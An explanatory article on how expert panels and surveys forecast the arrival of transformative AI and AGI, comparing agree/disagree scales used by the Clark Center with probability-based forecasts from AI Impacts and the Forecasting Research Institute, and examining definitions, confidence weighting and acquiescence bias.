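# Asking Expert Panels When Transformative AI Will Arrive: Agreement Scales, Probabilities and Formal Forecasts

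## Transformative AI, probability and expert panels

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Whether and when it will arrive matters for decisions about schools, pensions, power grids and law. Nobody can measure this in advance, so governments, journalists and researchers ask experts. Some experts choose an answer between "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree", while others give a probability or a year.

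In late 2025 the Kent A. Clark Center for Global Markets, at the University of Chicago's business school, asked its panel of US economists to agree or disagree that AI adoption will bring "a substantial increase in the growth rates of real per capita income" to the United States and Western Europe within ten years. The Center's *AI and Growth* reports that the two "agree" answers together made up 46% of the vote, weighted by each economist's stated confidence.

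The 46% figure is a share of votes, not the probability of faster growth, and a vote does not reveal the probability behind it. The statement could also be true if AI's effect on growth fell far short of transformative. Since September 2022 the Clark Center has used "substantial" for any effect large enough to make a difference that matters for the behaviour in question. Ricardo Reis of the London School of Economics is on the European panel, which voted on the same statement. In a comment published with the votes, he put the likely gain in productivity growth at 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points and called that significant. A gain of that size would raise an economy's growth from 2% a year to about 3%, far below the thresholds that AI forecasters use.

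The time window also matters. An earlier poll, the Clark Center's *AI and Productivity Growth*, used similar wording but asked about growth in the two decades after the first ten years of AI use. An economist who thinks that firms need fifteen years to reorganise around a new technology could agree with the earlier statement and disagree with the later one without changing her mind.

### What counts as the event

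The comparison with the Industrial Revolution comes in several wordings. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* quotes the one that the researcher Ajeya Cotra used in a forecasting model, which describes software with "at least as profound an impact on the world's trajectory as the Industrial Revolution". This wording captures what people care about, but it is hard to turn into a forecast that someone can later mark right or wrong, because historians still argue over when the Industrial Revolution began.

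Some forecasters therefore replace the comparison with a number. The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how well people predict, counted AI as transformative if the world's real GDP (its annual output, adjusted for inflation) in some year exceeds 115% of the highest figure for any earlier full year. With *Y*ₜ for output in year *t*, the condition is

*Y*ₜ > 1.15 × (the largest *Y*ₛ of any earlier year *s*).

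Comparing output with its previous peak, rather than with the previous year, excludes recoveries. If a disaster cuts output from 100 to 85 and output recovers to 99 the next year, the economy has grown by more than 16% but has not passed its old peak. Oddly, though, an economy that grew at 14% a year for three decades would never qualify, even though it would end up about fifty times larger. The wording also does not mention AI, so a boom with some other cause would count.

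Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by what machines can do, and most writers use the term for AI that matches or exceeds people across most non-physical work. The exact wording varies between exercises. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) from the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level in a wide range of domains. In one survey that Hadshar describes, the Forecasting Research Institute defined it as either cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or AI that powers a comparably profound transformation, and the second option overlaps with transformative AI.

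Others prefer a checklist. In a question about "advanced AI", the Institute specified a single system that can

- reliably pass a two-hour Turing test against questioners who are trying to expose it,
- answer questions across many expert fields,
- solve programming problems of the kind set in job interviews, and
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play.

It also asked for the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Checklist definitions are easier to judge, but they are also easier to get wrong. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers organisation, criticises one popular four-part definition as too strict, because it includes robotics, and too lax, because a system could satisfy it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

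The most demanding of these targets is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), as defined by AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, defines HLMI as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents are told to ignore tasks where being human is itself the qualification, such as sitting on a jury, and to think of "feasibility, not adoption". They are also told to assume that science continues without major disruption, so their answers are conditional forecasts, which apply only if no war or collapse intervenes.

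Cotra, quoted by Hadshar, calls HLMI a stronger condition than transformative AI, because machines that only complement human workers could transform the world. AI Impacts asks about HLMI and, separately, about the "full automation of labor", in which machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than humans. Although the two questions sound nearly identical, researchers' answers to them are decades apart. Even specialists misread the difference. Sarma and colleagues explain that the occupation question requires economic deployment as well as capability, but its text contains the same instruction as the HLMI question to consider feasibility, not adoption.

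Suppose that by 2034 AI systems do nearly all desk work as well as people do and for less money, so AGI has arrived. But banks, hospitals and ministries reorganise slowly, and incomes in rich countries grow no faster than they did in 2025. Around 2041 the change reaches laboratories and factories, and world output ends the year 17% above its previous peak, which meets the growth threshold for transformative AI. Electricians still rewire old houses better than any robot (house wiring is on AI Impacts' own list of milestones), so HLMI does not arrive until 2058.

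Someone who foresaw all of this perfectly would answer 2034, 2041 or 2058, depending on the term in the question. The same person would have voted "disagree" on the Clark Center's statement, whose ten-year period ends in 2035. The milestones could also come in a different order. If laboratories had machines for every task in 2034 and governments then licensed only a handful of them, HLMI would come first and growth might never reach the threshold.

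### What a probability by a date means

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, a 50% chance by 2045 and a 75% chance by 2070. Each probability covers every year up to its date, so "50% by 2045" means the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely to arrive by the end of 2045 as not. It doesn't mean the forecaster expects AGI to arrive in 2045 itself.

Because AGI by 2030 is also AGI by 2045, the numbers can only rise or stay level as the date moves later. Plotted against the calendar they trace a climbing curve, which statisticians call a cumulative distribution function. If *T* is the year of arrival, the curve is

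*F*(*t*) = the probability that *T* is no later than *t*.

Subtracting one cumulative probability from another gives the chance of arrival between two dates. The chance of arrival after 2030 but by 2045 is 50% − 10% = 40%. The 25% left after 2070 covers both later arrival and "never". The curve also gives the forecaster's later probabilities, if only the passing of time changes them. If 2045 ends without AGI, the 50% assigned to arrival by then is ruled out, and the chance of arrival by 2070 becomes (75 − 50) ÷ (100 − 50) = 50%.

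The median year is the year in which the curve reaches 50%, in this case 2045. It is not necessarily the most likely year, and it is not an average. A forecaster who gives even a small chance that AGI never arrives has no finite average date, and one who gives AGI only a 40% chance of ever arriving has no median year either.

A median year leaves out most of what a planner would want to know. Suppose one forecaster gives transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2045, while another gives 1% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 95% by 2055. Both have the same median, but the first thinks arrival by 2030 is ten times as likely. For this reason, Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, urges people who summarise surveys to give at least two points on the probability curve. He uses the years in which the probability reaches 20% and 80%.

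AI Impacts asks each respondent for only three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of the respondents are given the probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supply the years, while the other half are given the years and supply the probabilities. This difference in wording alone changes the forecast dates. Grace and colleagues then fit a gamma distribution, a standard type of smooth curve, to each person's three points.

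Fitting a gamma curve is convenient, but it can distort people's answers. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it generally cannot pass through three points. Adamczewski found one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years and whose fitted curve put it at 99.98%. Every gamma curve also eventually approaches 100%, so it cannot represent a chance that the answer is "never". Adamczewski tried a more flexible method that reproduces each person's answers exactly, and it changed the combined result only slightly, so the distortion matters more for individuals than for the group.

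AI Impacts finally averages all the individual curves, year by year. Its headline median year is the year this average curve crosses 50%, which may be a year that no respondent gave. Other organisations report the "median expert", the middle respondent when the answers are put in order. If three forecasters have median years of 2032, 2045 and 2090, the median forecaster's median year is 2045, and it would still be 2045 if the third forecaster's year were much later.

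### Panels, surveys, tournaments and platforms

A standing panel is a selected group of people who answer a series of questions over time. Chicago Booth's *Clark Center Panels* describes its panelists as senior faculty at the most elite research universities in the United States and Europe. The US ballot for the AI-and-growth statement lists 45 panelists, and the European ballot lists 49, seven of whom did not answer. Panelists vote under their own names and may add a comment. Because the membership stays much the same, a shift between two polls on the same statement mostly reflects people changing their minds.

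The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is also a standing panel, but its members give numerical estimates. In the survey wave reported in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, members estimated when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. Superforecasters (people with a record of accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-range questions) and members of the public also answered.

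A discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* concerns one of the panel's less direct questions, which asked experts to estimate what share of the panelists would later say that a "rapid progress" scenario best matched the state of AI. The answers are forecasts of colleagues' opinions, and the Institute reworded its report after a critic objected that it had presented them as plain probabilities.

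Instead of using a fixed list of experts, a mass survey invites a broader group. In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could reach who had published in the previous year at any of six leading AI venues, and 15% took part, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, to avoid attracting people with strong views on risk. Each respondent sees a random selection of the questions. Of the 2,778 participants, 1,714 answered on HLMI and 774 on the full automation of labour.

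Each round surveys a new year's authors, so the results can change because the respondents are different as well as because opinions have shifted. Publication can also be slow, and the latest round's answers were more than eighteen months old when they appeared. That round began in December 2024 and was published in September 2026, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio.

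Participants in a forecasting tournament compete for rewards based on accuracy and usually have weeks or months to work on their forecasts. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, another project of the Forecasting Research Institute, ran for four months in 2022. Its 169 forecasters worked in teams, argued with one another and wrote out their reasons. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

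A forecasting platform has no such closing date. On Metaculus, the best-known platform for AI questions, members of the public enter probabilities and revise them whenever they like, and the site displays a running combination of their forecasts. Its main AGI question has drawn nearly 2,000 forecasts. Nobody selects the forecasters, and 80,000 Hours suspects they are unusually interested in AI.

| Exercise | Type | Who answers | How many | Answer format |
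|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark Center panels | Standing panel | Senior academic economists | 45 on the US ballot and 49 on the European ballot about AI and growth | Agreement scale, plus a confidence rating |
| AI Impacts surveys | Mass survey | Authors at leading AI venues (two until 2022, six since) | 352 in 2016; 738 in 2022; 2,778 in 2023; 1,580 in 2024 | Three pairs of a year and a probability for each milestone |
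| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | Standing panel | AI experts; superforecasters and the public for comparison | Three groups, with separate results for each | Probabilities, years and quantities |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | Tournament | Superforecasters and experts | 80 superforecasters and 89 experts | Probabilities and years with written reasons; an agreement scale in a follow-up survey |

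## How a five-point agreement scale turns a belief into an answer

An economist on the Clark Center's panel may have detailed views about how large AI's effect on growth will be, how soon it will come and what could prevent it, but she can tick only one answer on her ballot. She gets from her views to that answer in four steps, and someone with the same views could choose differently at each step.

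A panelist first decides what the statement means, for instance whether an extra half a percentage point of growth a year is a "substantial increase". Then she judges how probable that event is and compares the probability with her agreement threshold, the lowest probability at which she is willing to tick "agree". Nobody asks her what her threshold is, and she may never have put a number on it. If the probability reaches her threshold, she still has to choose between "agree" and "strongly agree".

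Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, describe a similar sequence for survey questions in general. Respondents read the statement, work out which quantity the researcher wants to measure, place themselves on that quantity and translate the result into a degree of agreement. In "I am usually happy", the quantity is frequency, as indicated by the word "usually". The quantity is harder to identify in a statement about future growth, which has a word for the size of the effect but none for its probability, which is what a forecaster most wants to know.

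A panelist agrees that an event will happen if the probability she gives it is at least as high as her threshold for agreeing. A panel can therefore show more agreement than another even though its mean probability is lower. For example, suppose two panels each have ten experts, all with a threshold of 50%. If everyone on the first panel gives the event a 55% chance, all ten agree, and the mean probability is 55%. If five experts on the second panel give it a 95% chance and five give it 40%, only half agree, but the mean probability is 67.5%.

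The share agreeing is therefore not a probability, and it can't reliably rank two panels. It can also change when nobody's beliefs do. If everyone's threshold for agreeing rises from 50% to 60%, agreement falls from 100% to zero on the unanimous panel and stays the same on the divided one.

The share of a panel that agrees with a statement only loosely limits what the panel's mean probability could be. Suppose 46% of a panel agrees and everyone uses a 50% threshold. Those who agree could hold any probability from 50% to 100%, and the rest could hold anything below 50%. The panel's mean probability could then be as low as 23% or as high as almost 73%. The range is wider if the thresholds are unknown.

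Different interpretations of the event can split people in the same way. Two economists might both expect AI to add 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, with the same uncertainty (a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.4). If one counts 0.5 points or more as substantial, she gives the statement a 60% chance of being true. If the other sets the threshold at one point, he gives it 16%. She would then agree with the statement and he would disagree, even though they differ only on what "substantial" means.

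### How economists read the statement about growth

In the "AI and Growth" poll of late 2025, panelists rated the claim that AI would substantially raise income growth within ten years. They could choose "strongly agree", "agree", "uncertain", "disagree" or "strongly disagree".

When votes are weighted by confidence, 4% of the Clark Center's US panel strongly agreed, 42% agreed, 47% were uncertain and 8% disagreed (the total is 101% because of rounding). The European figures were 2%, 42%, 50% and 6%. The two sets of results are very similar, but the panelists' comments suggest that they were not all answering the same question.

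Olivier Blanchard of the Peterson Institute came closest to publishing his own threshold. He agreed with the statement in the Clark Center's European poll, explaining that he put the increase in productivity growth at "0.5% or more with prob >.5". So a better-than-even chance of a half-point increase was enough for him to agree. He also noted that he meant productivity growth, not necessarily output growth, while the statement concerned income.

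Darrell Duffie of Stanford used a looser rule. He told the Clark Center that he had clicked "agree" despite "my uncertainty around my median scenario of higher income". Half of the probability lies on either side of a median scenario, so he was roughly applying a 50% threshold to higher income, rather than to a substantial rise in its growth rate.

Ivan Werning of MIT wrote that AI's aggregate effects would be positive, but that whether they would be substantial was "highly uncertain and debatable". According to the Clark Center's *Methodology*, its polls call an effect "measurable" when the direction is clear but experts might differ on whether the effect is substantial. Werning could presumably have agreed with the statement if it had said "measurable". So could Antonio Fatás of INSEAD, who expected somewhat higher growth and called "substantial" the key word. The Center defines a substantial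 effect as one large enough to matter for "the behavior involved". That definition suits a poll about whether a tax will make people drive less, but it does not help much with a growth rate, because it isn't obvious whose behaviour is meant.

For Eric Maskin of Harvard the doubt was about timing. He saw general agreement that AI would help, and considerable uncertainty about when.

Daron Acemoglu of MIT began his comment with "Huge uncertainty" and disagreed with the statement, reasoning that the applications needed for large gains did not exist yet and that complex organisations would take time to adopt them. Duffie was also uncertain but agreed, while others who were uncertain ticked "uncertain". How uncertain an economist feels evidently does not determine which box she chooses.

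Some of the differences concern accounting. James Stock of Harvard said he had answered about national income, which includes corporate profits, and was less confident about whether personal income would even rise or fall. Patrick Honohan of Trinity College Dublin expected growth partly from the spending on building AI tools. Someone with his reasoning could agree because of a boom in data-centre construction, even if AI did little for the firms that use it.

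Respondents may also measure an increase against different baselines. In an earlier European poll on nearly the same statement, John Vickers of Oxford told the Clark Center that he was assuming a comparison with a world without AI. Jan Eeckhout of Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona thought growth would "certainly" be higher than without AI, but was uncertain whether it would exceed the rates of past decades. Both voted "agree". If growth would otherwise have fallen from 2% to 1.5% and AI keeps it at 2%, growth has increased relative to a world without AI but not relative to the past.

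### What "strongly agree" and "uncertain" can mean

Saris and colleagues point out that people read "strongly" in two ways. Some take it to mean an extreme position on the thing being measured, such as being happy always rather than fairly often. Others take it to mean how sure they are. Someone who is quite certain of being neither happy nor unhappy might therefore strongly disagree with "I am generally a happy person" and be grouped with people who are very unhappy.

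Economists can strongly agree with a forecast for at least three different reasons. One gives the event a 95% chance. A second gives it only 65%, but he has studied the question for years and is sure of his view. A third puts the chance at 55% but expects growth to triple if it does rise. All three give the same answer, though their probabilities differ by as much as 40 points. Similarly, an economist who is certain that AI will add a modest 0.2 points to growth can strongly disagree, and so can a colleague who thinks AI will add nothing.

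"Uncertain" is worse. The Clark Center published every vote with its comment for the earlier US poll, "AI and Productivity Growth", so readers can see what people who ticked "uncertain" had in mind.

- Richard Thaler of Chicago Booth wrote "Seems unlikely but who knows?", which sounds like a probability well below 50%.
- Richard Schmalensee of MIT wrote "Too early to know", which is closer to having no view.
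- David Autor of MIT could see AI accelerating science and could also see it causing social chaos, so his distribution was wide, with good and bad outcomes far apart.
- Caroline Hoxby of Stanford was "confident that this is uncertain", because she had not seen any analysis that convinced her.

The Center offers "no opinion" as a separate answer, which should keep people without a view from choosing the middle option. But none of the 77 economists who voted on the US and European versions of this statement used it.

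The late-2025 result can mean different things depending on how one reads "uncertain". If we generously assume that "agree" means a probability of 60% or more, "disagree" means less than 40% and "uncertain" means the range between, the US votes are consistent with a mean probability anywhere from about 46% to 77%. If "uncertain" can mean any probability, as Thaler's and Hoxby's comments suggest it might, the range widens to roughly 27% to 95%.

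Some statements contain a probability word. One statement in the Clark Center's *AI, Innovation and Society* poll is that advances in AI "are likely to create deep challenges for society". A panelist who agrees is judging the challenges to be likely. But a panelist who strongly agrees could mean either that the challenges are almost certain or that they are almost certainly likely, and a reader can't tell which from the results.

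### Confidence ratings and weights

Along with the vote, each panelist gives a confidence rating from 1 to 10. The Clark Center uses the ratings as weights:

weighted share of an answer = (sum of the ratings of those who chose it) ÷ (sum of the ratings of everyone who responded).

If two economists agree with a confidence of 3 each and another answers "uncertain" with a confidence of 10, two thirds of the economists agree, but the share weighted by confidence is 6 ÷ 16, or 37.5%.

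In practice the weights rarely move the total that far. In the earlier US poll, 18 of 38 voters agreed, or 47%. Their ratings add up to 79 out of 173, or 46%. The Center's unweighted charts show 44%, because they also count panelists who didn't respond, which makes it 18 of 41.

Individuals can matter a good deal, though. Hoxby's rating of 10 gave her "uncertain" vote as much weight as the "agree" votes of five colleagues combined (Altonji, Bertrand, Chevalier, Duffie and Einav, whose ratings ran from 1 to 3). On the European panel, only Nicholas Bloom of Stanford strongly disagreed. He was one of 39 voters, or 2.6%, but his rating of 10 gave him 5.1% of the weighted vote.

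Weighting answers by confidence makes sense if a high rating marks someone who knows more, but the comments suggest that panelists also use the rating in several other ways. Christian Leuz of Chicago Booth agreed with the statement but rated his confidence at 2, explaining that his confidence interval was wide, "hence low confidence score". In a 2026 poll, Werning called his answer a "guesstimate" and gave it low confidence because uncertainty was high. Hoxby, by contrast, gave a 10 because she was sure that nobody could know yet. So an economist with a wide distribution can lose influence by ticking "agree" with low confidence, while a colleague with an equally wide distribution gains influence by ticking "uncertain" with high confidence.

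Hoxby's combination is unusual on this panel. pstblog's *explore igmforum* (2016), a blogger's tabulation of 8,402 responses from the US panel across many subjects, found that "uncertain" had the lowest average confidence of any vote, at 4.3, so weighting by confidence should normally shrink the "uncertain" share. It didn't on AI and productivity, where the US panelists who chose "uncertain" gave an average confidence of 4.6, against 4.4 for those who agreed. The gap is tiny, but it fits the comments, in which several people treat the uncertainty of AI's effects as a finding in its own right.

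### Why the polls do not form a trend

Barry Eichengreen of Berkeley, commenting on the earlier poll, worked out its period as "Between 2033 and 2053?", which places the US vote in 2023. The 2023 percentages below come from adding up the published ratings.

| Poll | Period of faster growth | Agree or strongly agree | Uncertain | Disagree or strongly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier poll, US | About 2033 to 2053 | 46% | 50% | 4% |
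| Earlier poll, Europe | The same | 42% | 53% | 5% |
| "AI and Growth", US | About 2025 to 2035 | 46% | 47% | 8% |
| "AI and Growth", Europe | The same | 44% | 50% | 6% |

The figure was still 46% after two and a half years, but the two periods asked about barely overlap, so economists could have moved a long way towards expecting faster results. Blanchard, for example, moved from being uncertain about the distant period to agreeing about the near one.

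Or perhaps many panelists overlooked the dates. Bloom strongly disagreed in the earlier poll partly because "10 years is far too fast for any big invention to change GDP", although the statement allowed thirty. He may have meant that ten years of use would be too few to have later effects, but the simpler reading is that he had the wrong period in mind. Maskin chose "uncertain" on the US version because a very substantial increase "may take longer than 10 years", and Steven Kaplan of Chicago Booth also wrote only about the next ten years. If enough panelists were answering a vaguer question, such as whether AI is important for growth, we would expect similar percentages.

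The US panel had also changed. Ten of the 45 names on the late-2025 ballot were not on the earlier one, and six of the earlier members were no longer listed.

Fewer panelists agreed when the claimed effect was larger. A companion statement in the earlier poll said that AI's impact on growth would be "substantially bigger" than the internet's had been over the previous two decades. Of the same 38 US voters, 8 agreed, compared with 18 for the other statement. Not all eight expected faster growth. Acemoglu agreed but explained that AI in its current direction could slow growth in many emerging economies. The statement did not cover those economies, though its wording allowed for a harmful impact. His vote was counted with those of people who expected AI to raise growth more than the internet had.

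Neither growth poll asks whether or when transformative AI will arrive. In May 2026, the Center polled US panelists about AI and work, asking whether AI use over ten years would substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026), almost two thirds of the weighted vote was uncertain, a quarter disagreed and fewer than 10% agreed. More than half agreed that AI would hurt the earning potential of substantial numbers of high-skilled workers, and nearly 70% agreed that it would make the returns to education substantially more uncertain.

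The unemployment statement is a little closer to the question of whether machines will match human workers, but someone who expected them to could still reject it. Erik Hurst of Chicago Booth told the Clark Center that technologies that displace labour have historically reduced the share of people in the workforce rather than raised the unemployment rate, because the official rate excludes people who have stopped looking for a job. Stock also thought a smaller share of people in the workforce more likely than higher unemployment. Acemoglu took "use of artificial intelligence" to mean AI as companies now design and deploy it, which excludes a future system able to do most office work. None of the eight newest polls on the Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel* page in autumn 2026 is about AI; they cover subjects such as Social Security, defence procurement and city-owned grocery stores.

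### Experiments with agree/disagree questions

Survey researchers have long distrusted this format, mainly because of acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. Saris and colleagues count more than a hundred studies that have found it in some respondents. There are three main explanations. Some people are agreeable by temperament. Some assume that the researcher believes the statement and defer to the researcher's higher status. Others save effort by agreeing as soon as they find a reason why the statement might be true.

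To detect acquiescence, researchers give two randomly chosen groups opposite statements. One group might read that doctors usually discuss a treatment with the patient before deciding on it, the other that they rarely do. Without acquiescence, the share agreeing with "usually" should match the share disagreeing with "rarely". If a larger share agrees with the first than disagrees with the second, some people are agreeing out of habit.

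An item-specific question avoids the statement altogether. It asks how often doctors discuss treatment and offers answers from "never or almost never" to "always or almost always". The respondent no longer has to translate a frequency into a degree of agreement. Saris and colleagues compared the two formats in the European Social Survey, which interviews random samples of people across Europe. Respondents answered questions on the same subject twice, about an hour apart, with random groups receiving different formats the second time. From the correlations among the answers the researchers estimated

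quality = reliability × validity.

Random error in answers lowers their reliability, and a person's habits in using the scale lower their validity. Quality, which reflects both, is the share of the variation in answers that comes from the opinion itself, so 1 would be perfect.

| Subject | Countries | Item-specific questions | Five-point agreement scale | Longer agreement scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
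| Doctors' conduct (two of three questions) | 14 | 0.74 to 0.76 | 0.18 to 0.40 | Not tested |
| How many immigrants to admit | 23 | 0.76 to 0.89 | 0.48 to 0.51 | 0.44 to 0.47 |
| Effects of immigration | 23 | 0.76 to 0.81 | 0.44 to 0.47 | 0.21 to 0.35 |

These large differences came mostly from validity. Extra answer options made agreement scales worse. Another experiment, on people's jobs, compared item-specific questions with a scale from "not at all true" to "very true" and found a smaller gap in the same direction, except in Belgium. Earlier, smaller studies by other researchers had given mixed results.

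The first row omits a question that complicates applying this result to AI. It asked whether doctors keep the whole truth from their patients. The item-specific version had a quality of only 0.21, while the agreement version with "usually" reached 0.48. Saris and colleagues suspect that respondents didn't know the answer, since patients can hardly tell what a doctor has withheld. No respondent can observe growth in 2035 either. The doctor question is a single item, and its estimates varied a lot between countries, so it doesn't show that agreement scales are better for forecasts. But it suggests that asking more directly won't give respondents knowledge they lack.

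It is also unclear how much acquiescence affects a panel of senior economists. They are unlikely to defer to the Clark Center's staff. A busy professor might agree to save effort, but only 8 of 38 agreed with the comparison with the internet and fewer than one in ten with the claim about unemployment, so there is no sign of indiscriminate agreement. A smaller bias is harder to exclude because the growth statements are all worded in the same direction. The Center could test for it by giving half the panel reversed versions, but with about twenty voters in each half, a single vote would change that half's result by five percentage points.

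A common remedy for acquiescence is to reverse some of the statements in a long questionnaire and average the answers. People who agree with everything then end up at or near the midpoint and look as if they have balanced views. Saris and colleagues object that there is no reason to think these people belong at the midpoint. Offering an explicit midpoint doesn't necessarily help either, as in the earlier example of the person who is firmly neither happy nor unhappy.

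For AI and growth, an item-specific question could ask how much AI will add to annual income growth over ten years and offer bands: zero or less, up to 0.5 percentage points, 0.5 to 1 point, more than 1 point. Blanchard and Reis volunteered answers of this kind in their comments. Two economists who both expect 0.6 points would tick the same box, even if they disagree about whether that is substantial. They would still be giving a best guess without indicating how likely it is to be wrong, which a survey can only learn by asking for probabilities. Some participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament answered in both formats, so their answers can be compared directly.

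### Where an agreement scale works well

Panels still use the format despite these faults because it is easy to use. The same five answers fit a statement about AI, flood insurance or house building, so organizers can write a new poll quickly and panelists don't have to learn a new scale. Most panelists also respond: 38 of 41 voted in the earlier US poll, and 41 of 45 in May 2026. AI Impacts' mass survey had a 15% response, but that isn't a fair comparison because panelists have already signed up to be asked. Still, few busy people would fill in a page of probabilities every time. Changing the format would also break the continuity of a long-running series, as even Saris and colleagues concede, although they advise against the format wherever there is a choice.

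The main objection to an agreement scale is that a tick doesn't show how probable the respondent thinks a future event is. This objection largely disappears for statements about what somebody *ought* to do, because they don't predict an event. The researcher wants to know whether respondents endorse the statement, which they can answer directly.

In 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, ran a survey of this kind, described in *New Survey* by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues. The researchers invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. They rated 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do, such as commissioning outside audits before releasing a powerful model. The scale had "neither agree nor disagree" in the middle. Experts could also answer "I don't know", and the researchers left those answers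 out of the averages.

On average, 85.2% of respondents somewhat or strongly agreed with a practice, and 4.6% disagreed. A majority agreed with every practice but one. Testing models for dangerous capabilities had 98% support. The most contested idea was that companies should not deploy models much more capable than any existing ones, but only 16.2% disagreed with it. Schuett and colleagues scored the answers from −2 for "strongly disagree" to 2 for "strongly agree". Respondents from the AI companies averaged 1.54, while academics averaged 1.16. This result is informative because the companies would have to carry out the practices.

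The percentages describe only the people the researchers invited, who were chosen with expertise and availability in mind. All 50 statements recommend something, so a habit of agreeing would raise every figure, although it would affect the ranking of practices less. Several statements also contain a word that makes them hard to reject. Hardly anyone opposes "appropriate" safety restrictions, or a pause in development when a company detects "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities. Two experts can both strongly agree that a company should pause, yet have in mind levels of danger that AI would reach years apart.

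## What changes when experts are asked for likelihoods instead

The closest thing to a direct comparison is a follow-up survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from November 2022 to February 2023, after the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament closed. The Institute asked tournament participants for the probability of AGI by 2070 and how strongly they agreed that "AGI will arise within the next 50 years", which for someone answering in 2022 means by the end of 2072.

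Hadshar reports that about 26% of superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a chance of 50% or more, but about 38% agreed or strongly agreed with the statement. Among experts, the figures were about 36% and 61%. A journalist could therefore truthfully write either that most experts agree AGI will arrive within fifty years or that the median expert gives it a one in four chance of arriving by 2070.

| | Superforecasters | All experts | AI specialists only |
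|---|---|---|---|
| People who gave a probability of AGI | 78 | 59 | 23 |
| Median chance of AGI by 2070 | 13% | 25% | 20% |
| Gave AGI by 2070 a chance of at least 50% | About 26% | About 36% | Not given |
| Agreed that AGI will arise within 50 years | About 38% | About 61% | Not given |
| Median chance of transformative AI (growth above 15%) by 2070 | 3.8% | 16% | 15% |
| Median chance of growth above 15% by 2100 | 3% | 10% | 5% |

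Most of the experts do not specialise in AI. The Institute also recruited people who study nuclear weapons, biological risks and catastrophes in general.

### Why more people agreed than gave AGI even odds

One possible explanation is that experts agree AGI will arise even when they give it a low probability. Suppose the same experts answered both questions, understood them in the same way and agreed whenever their probability reached a shared threshold. The median probability was 25%, so at least half of them gave AGI a 25% chance or less. Since 61% agreed, the threshold could be no higher than 25%, and some experts would have agreed that AGI will arise while thinking it at least three times as likely not to. For superforecasters, the shared threshold would be between 13% and 50%, which is easier to believe.

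Experts have different thresholds for agreeing with a statement, but that doesn't fully explain the discrepancy. If at least half the experts gave a probability of 25% or less and 61% agreed, then at least 11% of them, or about six people, did both. A low threshold alone would be a strange explanation for their answers.

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements, would also produce a gap in this direction, but nobody can measure its effect without a reversed version of the statement. It would have to explain why the gap is about twice as large for experts as for superforecasters. It might, because a slight tendency to agree matters most for people already near their threshold for agreeing, and more of the experts may have been near theirs.

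The two extra years explain very little. During the tournament, some participants had also estimated when Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Between 2050 and 2100, the experts' median probability rises by about 0.8 percentage points a year and the superforecasters' by about 1.1. At those rates, two more years add roughly two points, which might lift an estimate of 49% above 50% but not an estimate of 25%.

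The meaning of "AGI" could matter much more. The probability question included the Institute's definition, which requires AI to replace human labour or be just as transformative. The statement used only the term "AGI", so a respondent could easily have assumed a less demanding definition.

Answers to the Bostrom question suggest how much the definition matters. Experts who took part in both the tournament and the follow-up survey gave a median probability of 45.5% that Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by 2050, and 86% by 2100. Interpolating linearly gives about 62% by 2070, compared with the 25% that experts gave for AGI under the survey's definition. For superforecasters, the corresponding figures are about 43% and 13%. An expert who read "AGI" as whatever Bostrom would call AGI could therefore agree with the statement while using an ordinary 50% threshold.

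This is probably the best single explanation for the experts' answers, but there is little evidence for it. Only 12 to 14 of the surveyed experts had answered the Bostrom question, and they did so in a tournament that, unlike the survey, rewarded accuracy and encouraged discussion. The explanation also fits the superforecasters' answers less well if they had the tournament's checklist for "advanced AI" in mind. Their median date for meeting that checklist was 2060, so at least about half of them should have agreed with the statement, but only 38% did.

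The year, the visible definition and the answer format all changed at once, and the Institute did not randomly assign people to different questions, so nobody can say how much of the gap the format caused. People who answered one question may also have adjusted their answer to the other to look consistent, which would have made the gap smaller. A cleaner experiment would use one definition and one date, and ask a random half of the experts for a probability and the other half whether they agree.

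### When the probabilities contradict each other

The participants were still inconsistent when asked for numbers. The experts' median probability of transformative AI by 2070, defined by the 115% growth threshold, was 16%. Their median probability of reaching the same threshold by 2100, in a separate question without the AI label, was 10%, despite the later date.

The probability for the later date should be at least as high. AI specialists had a bigger reversal, from 15% to 5%, and superforecasters had a small one, from 3.8% to 3%. The label may be responsible, since someone asked about "transformative AI" may think about what machines will be able to do, while someone asked about GDP may think about how rarely the world economy has grown quickly.

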